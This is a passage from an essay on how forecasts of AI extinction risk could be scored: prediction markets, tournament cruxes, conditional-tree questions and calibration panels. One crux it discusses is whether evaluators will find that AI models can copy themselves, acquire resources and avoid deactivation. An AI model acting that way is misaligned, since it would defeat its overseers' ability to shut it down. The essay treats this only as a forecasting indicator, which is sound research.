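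Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?* is about a different kind of future opinion, where "p(doom)" means the probability of extinction or something similarly bad. Traders gave a 69% chance that the median would be above 10%, and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%. Researchers who have seen AGI will know far more than anyone does today, and they will be estimating the danger that remains. A median of 15% would therefore not show that someone who said 5% beforehand misread the evidence she had.

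### Questions that resolve by 2030

Forecasters can also look for early events that should change their minds about extinction, which the adversarial collaboration called cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen.

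On average, the best crux would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap between the groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had hoped short-term disagreements would explain the long-term ones, and was sad to find little evidence for this. Outcomes in 2030 will therefore settle many arguments about AI progress but few about extinction. The tournament's early results support this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

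McCaslin and colleagues searched for better questions using what they call conditional trees. They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, in interviews, to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their risk estimates if it did or did not happen.

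The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, a measure of how much the forecasters expected the answer to change their estimates. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question in the comparison was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

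The method took a lot of work, and only eight people rated the questions. The ratings also depend on the forecasters' predictions of how they will change their minds, which may be wrong or unreasonable. For example, a sceptic who expects to stay at 0.1% whatever happens will rate every question as uninformative.

A panel could rule now on how much the evidence would justify raising the estimated probability of extinction if METR reached its worrying conclusion. Forecasters' conditional estimates could then be scored against that ruling, and their forecasts of METR's conclusion against the outcome in 2030. The link from METR's conclusion to extinction would still be a matter of judgment, but the panel would be judging one link at a time.

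### Panels that also rule on questions with answers

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose combining questions scored against actual outcomes with questions scored against other people's judgments. In one version, called shadowing, forecasters who answer a question about 2050 also predict another team's median answer, and learn within days how accurate that prediction was. Karger et al. treat scores based on other people's judgments as imperfect proxies, and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict objective results.

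Organisers could hold a panel to the same standard. They might give it 200 questions about AI milestones and smaller disasters, mixed with ten about extinction, and ask what probability the evidence supported on each forecast date. As the milestone questions resolved, they could check the panel's calibration.

The panel must rule on the milestones before it knows their outcomes. Otherwise, a panel could look perfectly calibrated by copying the outcomes, ruling 100% on everything that happened and 0% on everything else, so the check would reward leakage. Organisers could also measure the leakage by comparing these rulings with those of a panel that knew the outcomes. They could then use the result to correct rulings on extinction made by people who know that they survived.

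Checking small probabilities takes many questions. If a panel rules that 3% was justified for events that happen 8% of the time, detecting the error at two standard errors would take about 118 independent events. If the panel rules 0.12% and the true rate is 0.5%, detecting the error would take nearly 1,400. No set of AI milestones is that large, so organisers would need to add rare events from other fields or from simulated games. Karger and colleagues recommend simulated worlds for a related purpose, to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%.

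A panel that fails such a check does not deserve trust on extinction, but passing is less informative. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, yet their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. If organisers drew one panel from each group, both might pass every test and then, given the same file, one might rule that 3% was justified and the other 0.38%. Either panel would score a forecast of 20% worse than one of 3%, but they would disagree about whether 3% or 0.38% was the better forecast. A third panel, drawn from the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, might also pass and then rule that 20% was justified.
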